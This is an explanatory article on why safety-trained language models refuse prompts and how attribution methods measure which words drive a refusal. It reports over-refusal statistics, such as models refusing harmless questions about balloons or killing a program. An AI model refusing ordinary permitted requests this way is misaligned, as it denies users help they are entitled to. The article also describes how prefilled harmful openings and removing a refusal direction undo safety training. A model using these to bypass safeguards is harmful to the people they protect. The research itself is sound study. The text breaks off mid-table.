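# Why a Few Words in a Prompt Decide Whether a Language Model Refuses

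## Refusal, and four things that are called concentrated

A language model with safety training should refuse to answer "How do I blow up a house?" but should answer "How do I blow up a balloon?", which differs by only one word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked both questions to a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that they had fine-tuned on about a thousand ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The model refused both. Its reply about the balloon began with an apology and then advised caution when handling balloons.

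Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request a *false refusal*, and sometimes over-refusal or exaggerated safety. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, plus 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a minimal edit. For example, it pairs killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with killing a person. With the standing instructions that Meta first shipped, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were safe only because of their setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words, so that "killing" leads to a refusal whatever is being killed. They could not check this against the training data because Meta had published no details of it.

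Newer models make few false refusals on the early tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on several such test sets and found the older sets close to saturated. Harder prompts still produce false refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time, though the set has only twelve prompts, each tried five times.

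### From a prompt to its first word

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer turns the prompt into a sequence of tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_T$. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes this probability as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each new token depends on the prompt and the response so far.

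The model receives more text than the user typed, because the software wraps the message in a *chat template*, fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. In Llama 3's template, the question is followed by a marker that ends the user's turn, a header naming the assistant as the next speaker, and a blank line. The first response token comes directly after that. The template is identical for the house and the balloon, but the model's internal activations at its tokens can still reflect whether the content is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), activations at assistant-header tokens inserted partway through a response separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than activations at the response's own words.

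Pretraining on web text produces a *base model*, which continues text and has little tendency to refuse. The model learns to refuse in a later stage of training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the chat version 0%. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the chat version.

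The step between the two numbers in each pair is usually called *safety training*, and it comes in a few forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests $x$ with example responses $y$ written for them, including refusals, and adjust the weights to minimise $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which raises the probability of each response token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses, a reward function fitted to human judgements scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward function and trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

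When a chat model answers directly, there is no text between the prompt and the reply, so the decision to refuse has to occur at that boundary, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out. Refusals are also formulaic. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

### Reading a refusal off its first token

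Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) measured this regularity in *SDialog* by averaging the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct over many requests. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 for harmful requests, while the most likely opening for harmless ones was "Here", at only 0.26. To see how a small change to the prompt affects refusal, researchers can therefore run the model once and check the probability of "I" instead of generating and judging a whole reply.

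The first word of a response is a useful but imperfect stand-in for refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, checked it on some 36,700 responses by Llama-3.1-8B to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of everything else. Because answers outnumbered refusals by about nine to one, roughly 13% of the responses that began with "I" were not refusals. With Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, they had to count both "I" and "As" as refusal openings. That model refused so rarely that, by the same calculation, about 40% of the responses with those openings were not refusals. The check is also somewhat circular, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which favours "I".

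Other failures occur when the rest of a response doesn't match its opening. GPT-4 answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and Röttger and colleagues' program, which searched for "I'm sorry", counted the answer as a refusal. When a question contained a figure of speech, Llama 2 often refused and then answered anyway. Asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time.

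Some providers of commercial models run a separate filter that can block a request, so there may be no first token to read. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only when two judge models both labelled it one, and logged filter blocks separately. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), 266 of the model's 305 refusals on one set of medical questions came back as a refusal code with empty text.

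Such filters can react to wording as erratically as any model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, 89% of calls ended in refusal when the gamble was listed first, compared with 1% when the sure option was. The refusals came from a safety filter that returns no explanation, so nobody outside Anthropic can say what in the text triggered it. The first token is a decent measure of refusal for small open models that answer directly, once someone has checked which words their refusals begin with. It may not show the decision at all if a product has a filter in front of it or a model writes out a chain of thought before replying.

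### Four claims

Researchers describe refusal as concentrated, shallow or low-dimensional, and readers can easily take these for one finding. There are four:

1. A few tokens of the prompt carry most of the influence on whether the model refuses.
2. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the response.
3. One direction in the model's internal activations, or a few directions, governs refusal.
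4. Refusal depends on a small share of the model's neurons or other components.

Only the claim about prompt tokens directly concerns why "house" and "balloon" should get different treatment, and why they sometimes don't. Lexical overfitting is a loose version of that claim. XSTest shows that models refuse some safe questions containing alarming words, but it does not measure how much each word contributes to the refusal.

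The claim about response tokens is the easiest to confuse with the claim about prompt tokens, since both are about "a few tokens". Qi and colleagues call it *shallow safety alignment*. They paired the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with harmful answers, fed each answer to a chat model and its base model one token at a time, and compared the two models' predictions at every position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token $v$. It is zero where the predictions are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few response tokens than later on. Several tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were much like those of the base model, which had no safety training.

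In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. In ordinary text, compliance seldom follows a refusal, so a model that has learned to continue text will continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making that opening likely. Conversely, when the reply already contained the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

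Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's focus on the first few tokens of a response to the data. People who write example responses do not write the first half of a harmful answer and then a refusal, and a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" rarely produces a harmful beginning for reinforcement learning to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the training signal is also weaker for later tokens. An early response token influences every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) has a similar theorem, which states that later positions stay close to the base model through successive updates.

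Safety training does not have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in a staged order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at response positions 20 to 100. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses the conversation before giving a verdict, and training changes it most around the verdict token instead of the first token. The claim of shallowness therefore describes common training recipes and needs to be checked again for each new one.

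The remaining two claims are about the inside of the model. One concerns a *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space along which refused and answered prompts differ. Researchers can switch refusal off by removing this direction or on by adding it. But in one model that reasons in writing before answering, *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) could reverse only 39% of refusals this way with the chain of thought held fixed, and 70% with it deleted. The other claim concerns components, the parts of the network that produce refusal. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, looks for the parameters that four chat models use to recognise malicious questions.

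A toy model shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and each adds 0.2 to a refusal score, a number that rises with the chance of a refusal. The score is 2. The model then adds $2r$ to its activations, where $r$ is a fixed vector, and a later layer converts the component along $r$ into the probability of "I". Deleting any one token lowers the score only to 1.8, but deleting the component along $r$ removes the refusal. The refusal therefore depends equally on every token in the prompt, even though a single direction in the activations represents it.

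Now suppose "blow" contributes 1.9, the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.1, and the model stores copies of the verdict along twenty directions, any of which is enough to produce a refusal. One word then decides whether the model refuses, but removing one direction doesn't prevent the refusal. In either version, we can't infer from the weights on the prompt tokens how far into the response safety training reached. It could have altered only the first response token, or the first two hundred.

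Whether refusal is concentrated in a few directions is mostly independent of whether it is concentrated in a few neurons. Every neuron in a layer could write an equal share of $2r$, which gives one direction but no small group of neurons responsible for it. Conversely, one per cent of half a million neurons is five thousand, and five thousand neurons can write along a great many directions. The independence fails when the number of neurons is very small. If refusal depended on only three neurons, they could write along at most three directions.

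Real models may well show all four patterns at once, possibly with a common cause such as the boilerplate refusals in safety data. But evidence for one pattern is not evidence for another. For example, finding a refusal direction does not show that the model ignores most of the prompt.

The term "refusal tokens" has a different meaning in *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), where it refers to special tokens that a developer adds during fine-tuning. The developer puts one kind of token in front of refusals and another in front of answers, and the model learns to produce the matching token before it replies. When the model is in use, the software emits the refusal token only if its probability exceeds a threshold $T$, so an operator can make the model stricter or more lenient without retraining it. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, the paper's model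 rejected the premise and named H. G. Wells when the threshold was low, but answered 1952 when it was high. These tokens report or set the decision to refuse, but they do not identify the words in the user's question that led to it.

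## What it means for a token to contribute to a refusal

To claim that the word "house" led to a refusal, a researcher needs a *refusal score*, which measures the model's tendency to refuse, and an *attribution method*, which divides that score among the tokens of the prompt. A token's *contribution* is the part of the score that the method assigns to it. Researchers use several scores and methods, and the choice can determine whether a word appears to be the main cause of a refusal or irrelevant to it.

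### Scoring a refusal

The cheapest score uses only the first token of the response. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ for each model family, made up of the tokens most likely to begin that family's refusals. Their probabilities add up to an estimate $P$ of the probability of refusal, and the score is the log-odds of that estimate:

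$$s = \log \frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad P = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

The score is 0 when a refusal is as likely as not. It is about 2.9 when $P$ is 0.95, the average probability that Burdisso and colleagues measured for "I" after harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a one-token set was enough to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones.

A variant, the *first-token logit difference*, compares refusal openings only with openings that are typical of answers. Logits are the raw numbers $z_t$ that a model converts into probabilities. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of compliant openings, the difference is

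$$s = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) pools logits like this over eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step".

The two versions can disagree when a response opens with a token on neither list. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, choosing questions the model usually refused when they removed the answer options. With the options present, the model gave the correct letter a probability of about 0.77 and "I" less than 0.01. They then disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that promoted the letters most. The probability of the correct letter fell to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose to about 0.05. A prompt token can therefore lower the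 log-odds of refusal by making an opening on neither list more likely. The logit difference doesn't include the letters, so it falls only if the logit of "I" drops relative to those of openings like "Sure".

Someone also has to list the refusal tokens by hand, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* uses the same lists for every model so that the results are comparable, but those lists would miss a refusal that opens with "As an AI". "I" on its own is also ambiguous, because it could equally begin "I'd be happy to help". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct token by token, and in its examples "sorry" was the third token and the word expressing the refusal, such as "cannot", was the seventh.

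A longer opening removes some of the ambiguity. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored prompts to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-likelihood of a fixed refusal, "I can't". They appended the phrase to the prompt, ran the model, and added up the log-probabilities of the phrase's tokens:

$$s = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts, but it was a mediocre predictor. When one refused prompt and one answered prompt are drawn at random, the refused one has the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

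The level of these scores is also odd. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear model to them, and the cut-off that best separated refusals from answers was around −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. They took this as a sign that the phrase has a low probability even on prompts the language model refuses. That is hard to reconcile with the 88%, because a language model that usually refuses with "I can't" should give that phrase a high probability on such prompts. Their linear model had no intercept, which may have shifted its predictions. I would not read such a score as a probability without checking it, though it may still rank prompts usefully.

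*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) replaces the single phrase with a list and adds up the probabilities of every refusal on it, including "I cannot", "It is not ethical" and "No,". A longer list catches more refusals, but the sum still leaves out any that are worded differently. It can also include answers that aren't refusals, because "No," is the right answer to many yes-or-no questions. If one phrase on a list is the beginning of another, the sum counts the longer one twice.

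Projecting activations onto a refusal direction gives a score without using a word list. Researchers compute the direction $r$ as the difference between the model's average activation on prompts it refused and its average activation on prompts it answered. A new prompt's score is the component of its activation $h$ along $r$, $s = h \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$. Some researchers instead use the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $r$, which ignores the length of $h$.

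This score can mislead because a direction can separate two groups of prompts without having much effect on whether the model refuses. Habibi and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts at each layer of their model. The direction at layer 7 separated the two groups best, but after they removed it, the model still refused 9 of 16 harmful test prompts. The direction at layer 10 separated the groups slightly less well, but removing it stopped all 16 refusals, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless prompts. A score taken at layer 7 would partly measure how harmful a prompt looks, whether or not the model refuses it.

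The signal also varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model mostly refused, compared with 0.03 for benign text and 0.34 for a harmful reference set. In Qwen3-8B, the values for their questions clustered near zero, and they treated that model's results as only suggestive.

The judged refusal rate is closest to what users experience. Researchers sample several answers to the same prompt, have a program, a model or a person label each one, and take the share of refusals. This score is also the noisiest and takes the most work to measure. Epifantsev and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Llama. With ten answers and a true refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, and for the difference between two such rates it is 22 points. Reducing the second error to 5 points takes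 200 answers to each version of the prompt. A 20-token prompt with one altered version per token has 21 versions, including the original, and so needs 4,200 answers.

Judges make mistakes as well. In one part of *RefusalBench*, a judge model labelled 58.1% of responses "non-responsive", while two other judges gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. Many of the disputed responses were long technical answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies models that decline because they lack knowledge, reports a judge's label beside the first-token rate because an opener is "a propensity, not a guarantee". Studies of safety refusals could sensibly do the same by attributing the easily computed first-token score to the prompt's tokens, then checking on a sample of full answers that the score moves with real refusals.

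Even with these choices fixed, the scale of the score affects how concentrated a refusal appears to be in a few words. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.99. Masking "house" lowers this to 0.50, and masking "blow" lowers it to 0.90. In probabilities, the drops are 0.49 and 0.09, so "house" accounts for 84% of their sum. In log-odds, the drops are 4.6 and 2.4, so its share is 66%.

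### Leave-one-out ablation

The most direct attribution method is to take a token away and see what happens to the score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ tokens in the user's message, and let $s(S)$ be the refusal score when the model sees only the tokens in $S$, with the chat template left in place. The leave-one-out contribution of token $i$ is

$$c_i = s(N) - s(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A positive value means the token pushes the model towards refusal, and a negative value means it pushes towards an answer. To find these values, we score the full prompt, then score it again with each token removed in turn. This takes $n + 1$ forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), or 21 for a 20-token prompt. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) applied this method to refusals, calling it feature ablation, and also used SHAP and integrated gradients.

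It is hard to define what it means for a token to be "missing". Deleting "house" from "How do I blow up a house?" moves the question mark to an earlier position and leaves the question without an object. Replacing "house" with a neutral token keeps the positions intact but produces a sentence that nobody would write. Replacing it with "balloon" gives a natural sentence, but this measures what "house" contributes compared with "balloon" rather than with an empty slot. All three measurements are legitimate, and they can give different numbers.

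Words that the tokenizer splits cause another problem. If a long chemical name takes up four tokens, the model may still recognise it when one of them is masked, so each token gets a small contribution even if the whole name determines whether the model refuses. Masking the whole word solves this, but it doesn't measure the contributions of the word's parts.

### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures a token's effect only when every other token is present. Shapley values also account for its effect when some or all of the others are absent. Lloyd Shapley devised them in cooperative game theory to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Here they divide the refusal score among the tokens.

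Imagine revealing the tokens to the model one at a time in a random order. Each token changes the score by some amount when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Written as a sum over the sets $S$ of tokens that could already be visible, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\big]$$

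The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$ in a random order. In any single order, the changes add up to the score of the full prompt minus the score with everything hidden, so the averages do too: $\sum_i \phi_i = s(N) - s(\varnothing)$. Leave-one-out contributions need not add up to this difference.

The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the tokens. For 20 tokens that is $2^{20}$, just over a million forward passes, and each further token doubles the number. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a widely used set of tools for this. One simple estimator works as follows:

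1. Hide all the tokens and score the prompt.
2. Draw a random order and reveal the tokens in that order, scoring the prompt after each.
3. Credit each token with the change in score at the moment it appeared.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each token's credits.

With 100 orders and 20 tokens, this takes about 1,900 passes, because all orders have the same first and last scores. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. If a token's credit has a standard deviation of 2 across orders, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.2, and halving it takes 400 orders.

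Yuan and colleagues found that SHAP picked out the annotated trigger words in their prompts more often than the other two methods did. But Shapley values give equal weight to every position at which a token could be added, so in a 20-token prompt, half the weight in a token's value comes from cases where the model sees nine or fewer of the other nineteen tokens. Most of those fragments are not sentences. A word could get much of its value from making a refusal more likely when it appears almost alone, even if the full question makes it harmless.

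### Integrated gradients

Masking uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who can see inside the model can also use its gradients. Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding, and the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the vector changes.

*Integrated gradients* adds up these rates along a path. Let $e$ stand for the embeddings of the whole prompt and $b$ for a *baseline*, a set of embeddings meant to represent the absence of content, such as all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the prompt and gives token $i$ the contribution

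$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i}\, s\big(b + \alpha (e - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. At each step, it blends the baseline and the prompt in some proportion $\alpha$, runs the model forward to get the score, and runs a backward pass to get the gradients for all the tokens at once. After the last step, it averages each token's gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the token's embedding and its baseline. With 50 steps, this takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes however many tokens the prompt has, though a longer prompt makes each pass slower.

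The contributions add up to the total change in score, a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = s(e) - s(b)$$

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the gradients multiplied by the direction of travel give the score's rate of change, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness also provides a way to check the calculation, which needs more steps if the contributions do not add up to the total change.

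It provides no check on the baseline. Suppose the prompt scores 4. If an all-zero baseline scores −3, the method divides 7 points among the tokens. If a row of padding tokens scores 1, the method divides only 3, and may do so in different proportions. No baseline is obviously right. An all-zero embedding usually corresponds to no token in the vocabulary, and a point halfway between zero and "house" isn't a word either, so the model is scoring inputs unlike anything in its training.

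Yuan and colleagues used layer integrated gradients, a version that can start from the activations at an internal layer instead of the embeddings. They chose it because different layers capture different levels of abstraction. But after the first few layers, the activation at the position of "house" also carries information from the earlier words "blow up", so a contribution assigned to that position no longer belongs to "house" alone.

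### Gradient norms

A cheaper method takes the gradient once, at the prompt itself, and uses its length:

$$g_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i}\, s(e) \big\rVert$$

One forward and one backward pass give a gradient norm for every token. The norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that raises the refusal score from one that lowers it. In a request about killing a character in a novel, "killing" might push towards refusal and "novel" towards an answer, and both could have large norms. The norm measures how sensitive the score is to a token, which helps find places where an edit might matter, but it does not measure the token's current contribution to the score.

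Multiplying the gradient by the embedding, $e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} s(e)$, restores a sign. The result estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the absolute value of this product as one way to choose sensitive words for new training data. They also tried integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and found negligible differences. That is mildly reassuring about the constant-gradient assumption, but they were choosing up to 15 words per request, and two methods can select the same words while assigning them different scores.

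The assumption of a constant gradient fails when a prompt contains more alarming words than a refusal requires. A small change to any one of them may barely change the score. The gradients are then close to zero, even for words that would each be enough on its own to produce a refusal.

### Why attention weights are not contributions

Inside each attention head, a position in the text receives information from itself and earlier positions. The head gives each of them an attention weight $a_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the vector from position $i$. A large weight on "bomb" just before a refusal does not by itself show that "bomb" caused it, although the weights are convenient to use because the model already computes them.

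But the weight is only one factor in the product. If the refusal score depends on the component along a direction $r$, then position $i$ adds $a_i (v_i \cdot r)$ through this head. A token with a weight of 0.6 whose vector has no component along $r$ adds nothing, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a component of 30 adds 3. Weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a token lowers the refusal score. And the weights on a given prompt are the same whatever score we want to explain, whether it is the probability of "I" or the probability of "banana".

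By the middle of the network, each position holds a mixture of information from earlier tokens, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. A technique called *attention rollout* is meant to trace the mixture back. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used a version that averages the weights over all heads in each of the last four layers, adds a term for the information that stays in place, and multiplies the four results together. This accounts for some of the mixing, but it leaves out the vectors $v_i$, and with them the sign and size of what each token passes on. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's activation between attention steps.

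Epifantsev and colleagues took account of the vectors when they looked for the attention heads responsible for multiple-choice answers. They ranked heads by how much each one's output raised the logits of the answer letters, then disabled the top ones to see if the letters became less likely. A test like this is needed to find out what difference a head makes, because the attention weights only show where it is reading from.

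### The Token Sensitivity Score

Liu and colleagues developed the Token Sensitivity Score for models that write out their reasoning before answering. It is a form of leave-one-out ablation that uses the log-likelihood of a complete refusal as the score. They used it to find words to build harmless training questions around, and models trained on those questions refused fewer harmless requests.

They start from a harmful request and sample responses until they have one that refuses. This *reference refusal* has a reasoning part, $y_{\text{cot}}$, and a final answer, $y_{\text{ans}}$. They then replace one token $x_i$ of the request with a neutral mask and measure how much the probability of the same final answer changes:

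$$\mathrm{TSS}_m(x_i) = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \Big( \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{X}^{(i)}_m, y_{\text{cot}}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid X_m, y_{\text{cot}}, y_{<t}) \Big) \right|$$

Here $X_m$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{X}^{(i)}_m$ is the prompt with token $i$ masked, and $A$ is the set of token positions in the final answer. The subscript $m$ stands for the formatting around the request. Liu and colleagues use three versions: the bare request, the request in its chat template, and the request in that template with an added instruction to reason before answering. The final score is the average over the three.

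The software feeds the model the reference refusal and reads off the probability of every token in it in a single pass, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. A request of $L$ tokens takes $L + 1$ passes, one for the original and one for each masked version. A 20-token request therefore takes 21 passes for each kind of formatting, or 63 for all three.

Because the score uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the refusal. A token scores 1 if masking it lowers the average log-probability of the refusal from −0.2 to −1.2, which means it was supporting the refusal, but also if masking it raises the average from −1.2 to −0.2, which means it was opposing the refusal. The absolute value is taken before averaging over formats, so a token that supports refusal in one format and opposes it in another can still score highly. Within one format, however, a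 token that makes some words of the refusal more likely and others less likely may score close to zero. Keeping the signed values would take no extra computation.

The other limit comes from holding the reasoning fixed, which Liu and colleagues did to isolate the final decision from the exploration before it. The reasoning often repeats the request. In one of their examples, a safety-trained model, STAR-1, is given a request for fake reviews of a phone repair shop. Its reasoning first restates that the user wants "fake positive reviews", then concludes that it should refuse. Masking "fake" in the prompt would leave both the word and the conclusion in the reasoning, which the model reads just before it answers.

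The score therefore measures only the influence that passes directly from the prompt to the final answer. A word that steers the reasoning toward a refusal might matter a great deal and still receive a low score. To include that influence, a researcher would have to let the model write new reasoning for each masked prompt, probably several times, which would require most of the computation that the method avoids. The omitted influence could be large, since Yang and colleagues reversed far more of a reasoning model's refusals after deleting its chain of thought.

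Liu and colleagues acknowledge that masking one token at a time can also miss phrases. They tried masking two or three neighbouring tokens together, but models trained on the resulting word lists refused about 33% of harmless requests, compared with 28% for single tokens. This favours single tokens for choosing training data, but phrases may still matter to the refusals.

### Two tokens and a score of 10

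An invented example shows how much the methods' results can differ. A prompt has two tokens, A and B. The refusal score is 10 when the model receives both and 0 when it receives neither. There are three simple possibilities for the score when it receives only one.

Suppose first that both tokens are needed, so that either one alone scores 0. The house question is roughly like this, since blowing up a balloon and painting a house are both harmless. Leave-one-out gives each token 10, because removing either one takes the score from 10 to 0. The contributions add up to 20, twice the score. Shapley values average each token's contribution over the two possible orders. If A comes first, it adds nothing and B adds 10. If B comes first, the credits are reversed, so each token gets 5 on average.

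Now suppose that either token alone is enough to score 10. A request that names two different weapons might behave like this. Leave-one-out gives each token 0, because removing one leaves the other, and the score stays at 10. In the Shapley calculation, whichever token comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each token again gets 5.

Finally, suppose that A alone matters, and B has no effect with or without it. Both methods give A 10 and B 0.

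The gradient methods require a score for prompts in which a token is only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The simplest score for "both needed" is $10ab$, and for "either suffices" it is $10(a + b - ab)$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $10b$ in the first case and $10(1-b)$ in the second. At the full prompt, where $b = 1$, these gradients are 10 and 0, which match the leave-one-out values. Averaged along the path from 0 to 1, both are 5, which matches the Shapley values.

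| Method | Both needed | Either suffices | A alone matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Gradient × input at the full prompt | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 |

All four methods agree when only one token affects the score. When tokens interact, a token's contribution is defined only relative to the method used to measure it. Leave-one-out is the right method for finding out whether deleting one word would turn a false refusal into an answer, and its two zeros correctly show that deleting one word won't be enough. Shapley values or integrated gradients are better for dividing the whole score among the words.

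Because those two methods make the contributions add up neatly, they can't distinguish cases where both tokens are needed from cases where either suffices. Changing one word prevents the refusal if both are needed but does nothing if either suffices. The distinction also affects any measure of concentration. If either token suffices, the leave-one-out contributions add up to zero, so the top token's share of them is undefined.

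A researcher can recover the difference by removing tokens in pairs. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = s(N) - s(N \setminus \{i\}) - s(N \setminus \{j\}) + s(N \setminus \{i, j\})$$

In the example, it is 10 when both tokens are needed, −10 when either suffices and 0 when only A matters. A 20-token prompt has 190 pairs, so scoring the full prompt, then the prompt without each token and without each pair, takes 211 forward passes, about a ninth of what the Shapley estimate with 100 orders needed. This method would still miss a refusal that any one of three words could produce, because removing two of them leaves the third in place.

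## Testing whether an attribution is true of the model

An attribution method gives every token a score, but the score may not reflect the token's effect on refusal. An attribution is *plausible* if it highlights the words a person would pick, and *faithful* if it highlights the words that change the model's output. Most people asked why a model refused "How do I blow up a balloon?" would point to "blow up". If "How do I" caused the refusal, an attribution that highlighted "blow up" would be plausible but not faithful. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests the two properties separately, because a match with a human reference doesn't confirm that the selected text influenced the output.

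### Agreement with annotators

Yuan and colleagues built the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), a set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. Language models drafted the prompts, and people filtered and corrected them. Some of the unsafe prompts are minimal edits of safe ones. For example, strangling Christmas lights becomes strangling a person. Each prompt has a "Focus" annotation listing the key words that may cause a refusal.

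The team ran three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and compared the words each one highlighted with the Focus words. SHAP matched them with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and feature ablation with 0.71. The team treats these figures as each method's accuracy in finding the tokens that induce refusals, and uses SHAP from then on.

But the comparison measures plausibility. The annotations list words that looked likely to cause a refusal, and the paper reports no test of whether they caused Llama to refuse. When ablation highlights a word outside the Focus list, either the method or the annotators could be wrong. Feature ablation matches the annotations least, but it is the only one of the three methods that directly measures what happens when one word is removed from the full prompt.

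Many of the annotated prompts don't produce a refusal. In a separate test, four other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3, all answered every question that asked for a definition, such as one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.6% of the safe prompts and 68.5% of the unsafe ones, which leaves roughly 100 refusals among 580 prompts. The paper doesn't specify whether the accuracy figures cover only these refusals.

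The 0.82 score also lacks a clear baseline. Yuan and colleagues describe their measure as a token-level match to the annotated triggers. If it counts every token, a method that highlights nothing would score 0.9 on a ten-token prompt with one Focus word. A score for randomly chosen words would have provided a baseline.

### Suppressing the flagged words

The same paper contains something closer to a causal test, although its purpose was to reduce false refusals. Yuan and colleagues flagged words with SHAP and then tried three interventions: telling the model to ignore the flagged word, having a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid such words while keeping its intent, and reducing the model's attention to the flagged tokens. The third, which they call attention steering, also mildly suppressed logits. The table gives the compliance rate on safe prompts, then on unsafe prompts.

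| Model | No intervention | Ignore the word | Attention steering | Rephrasing |
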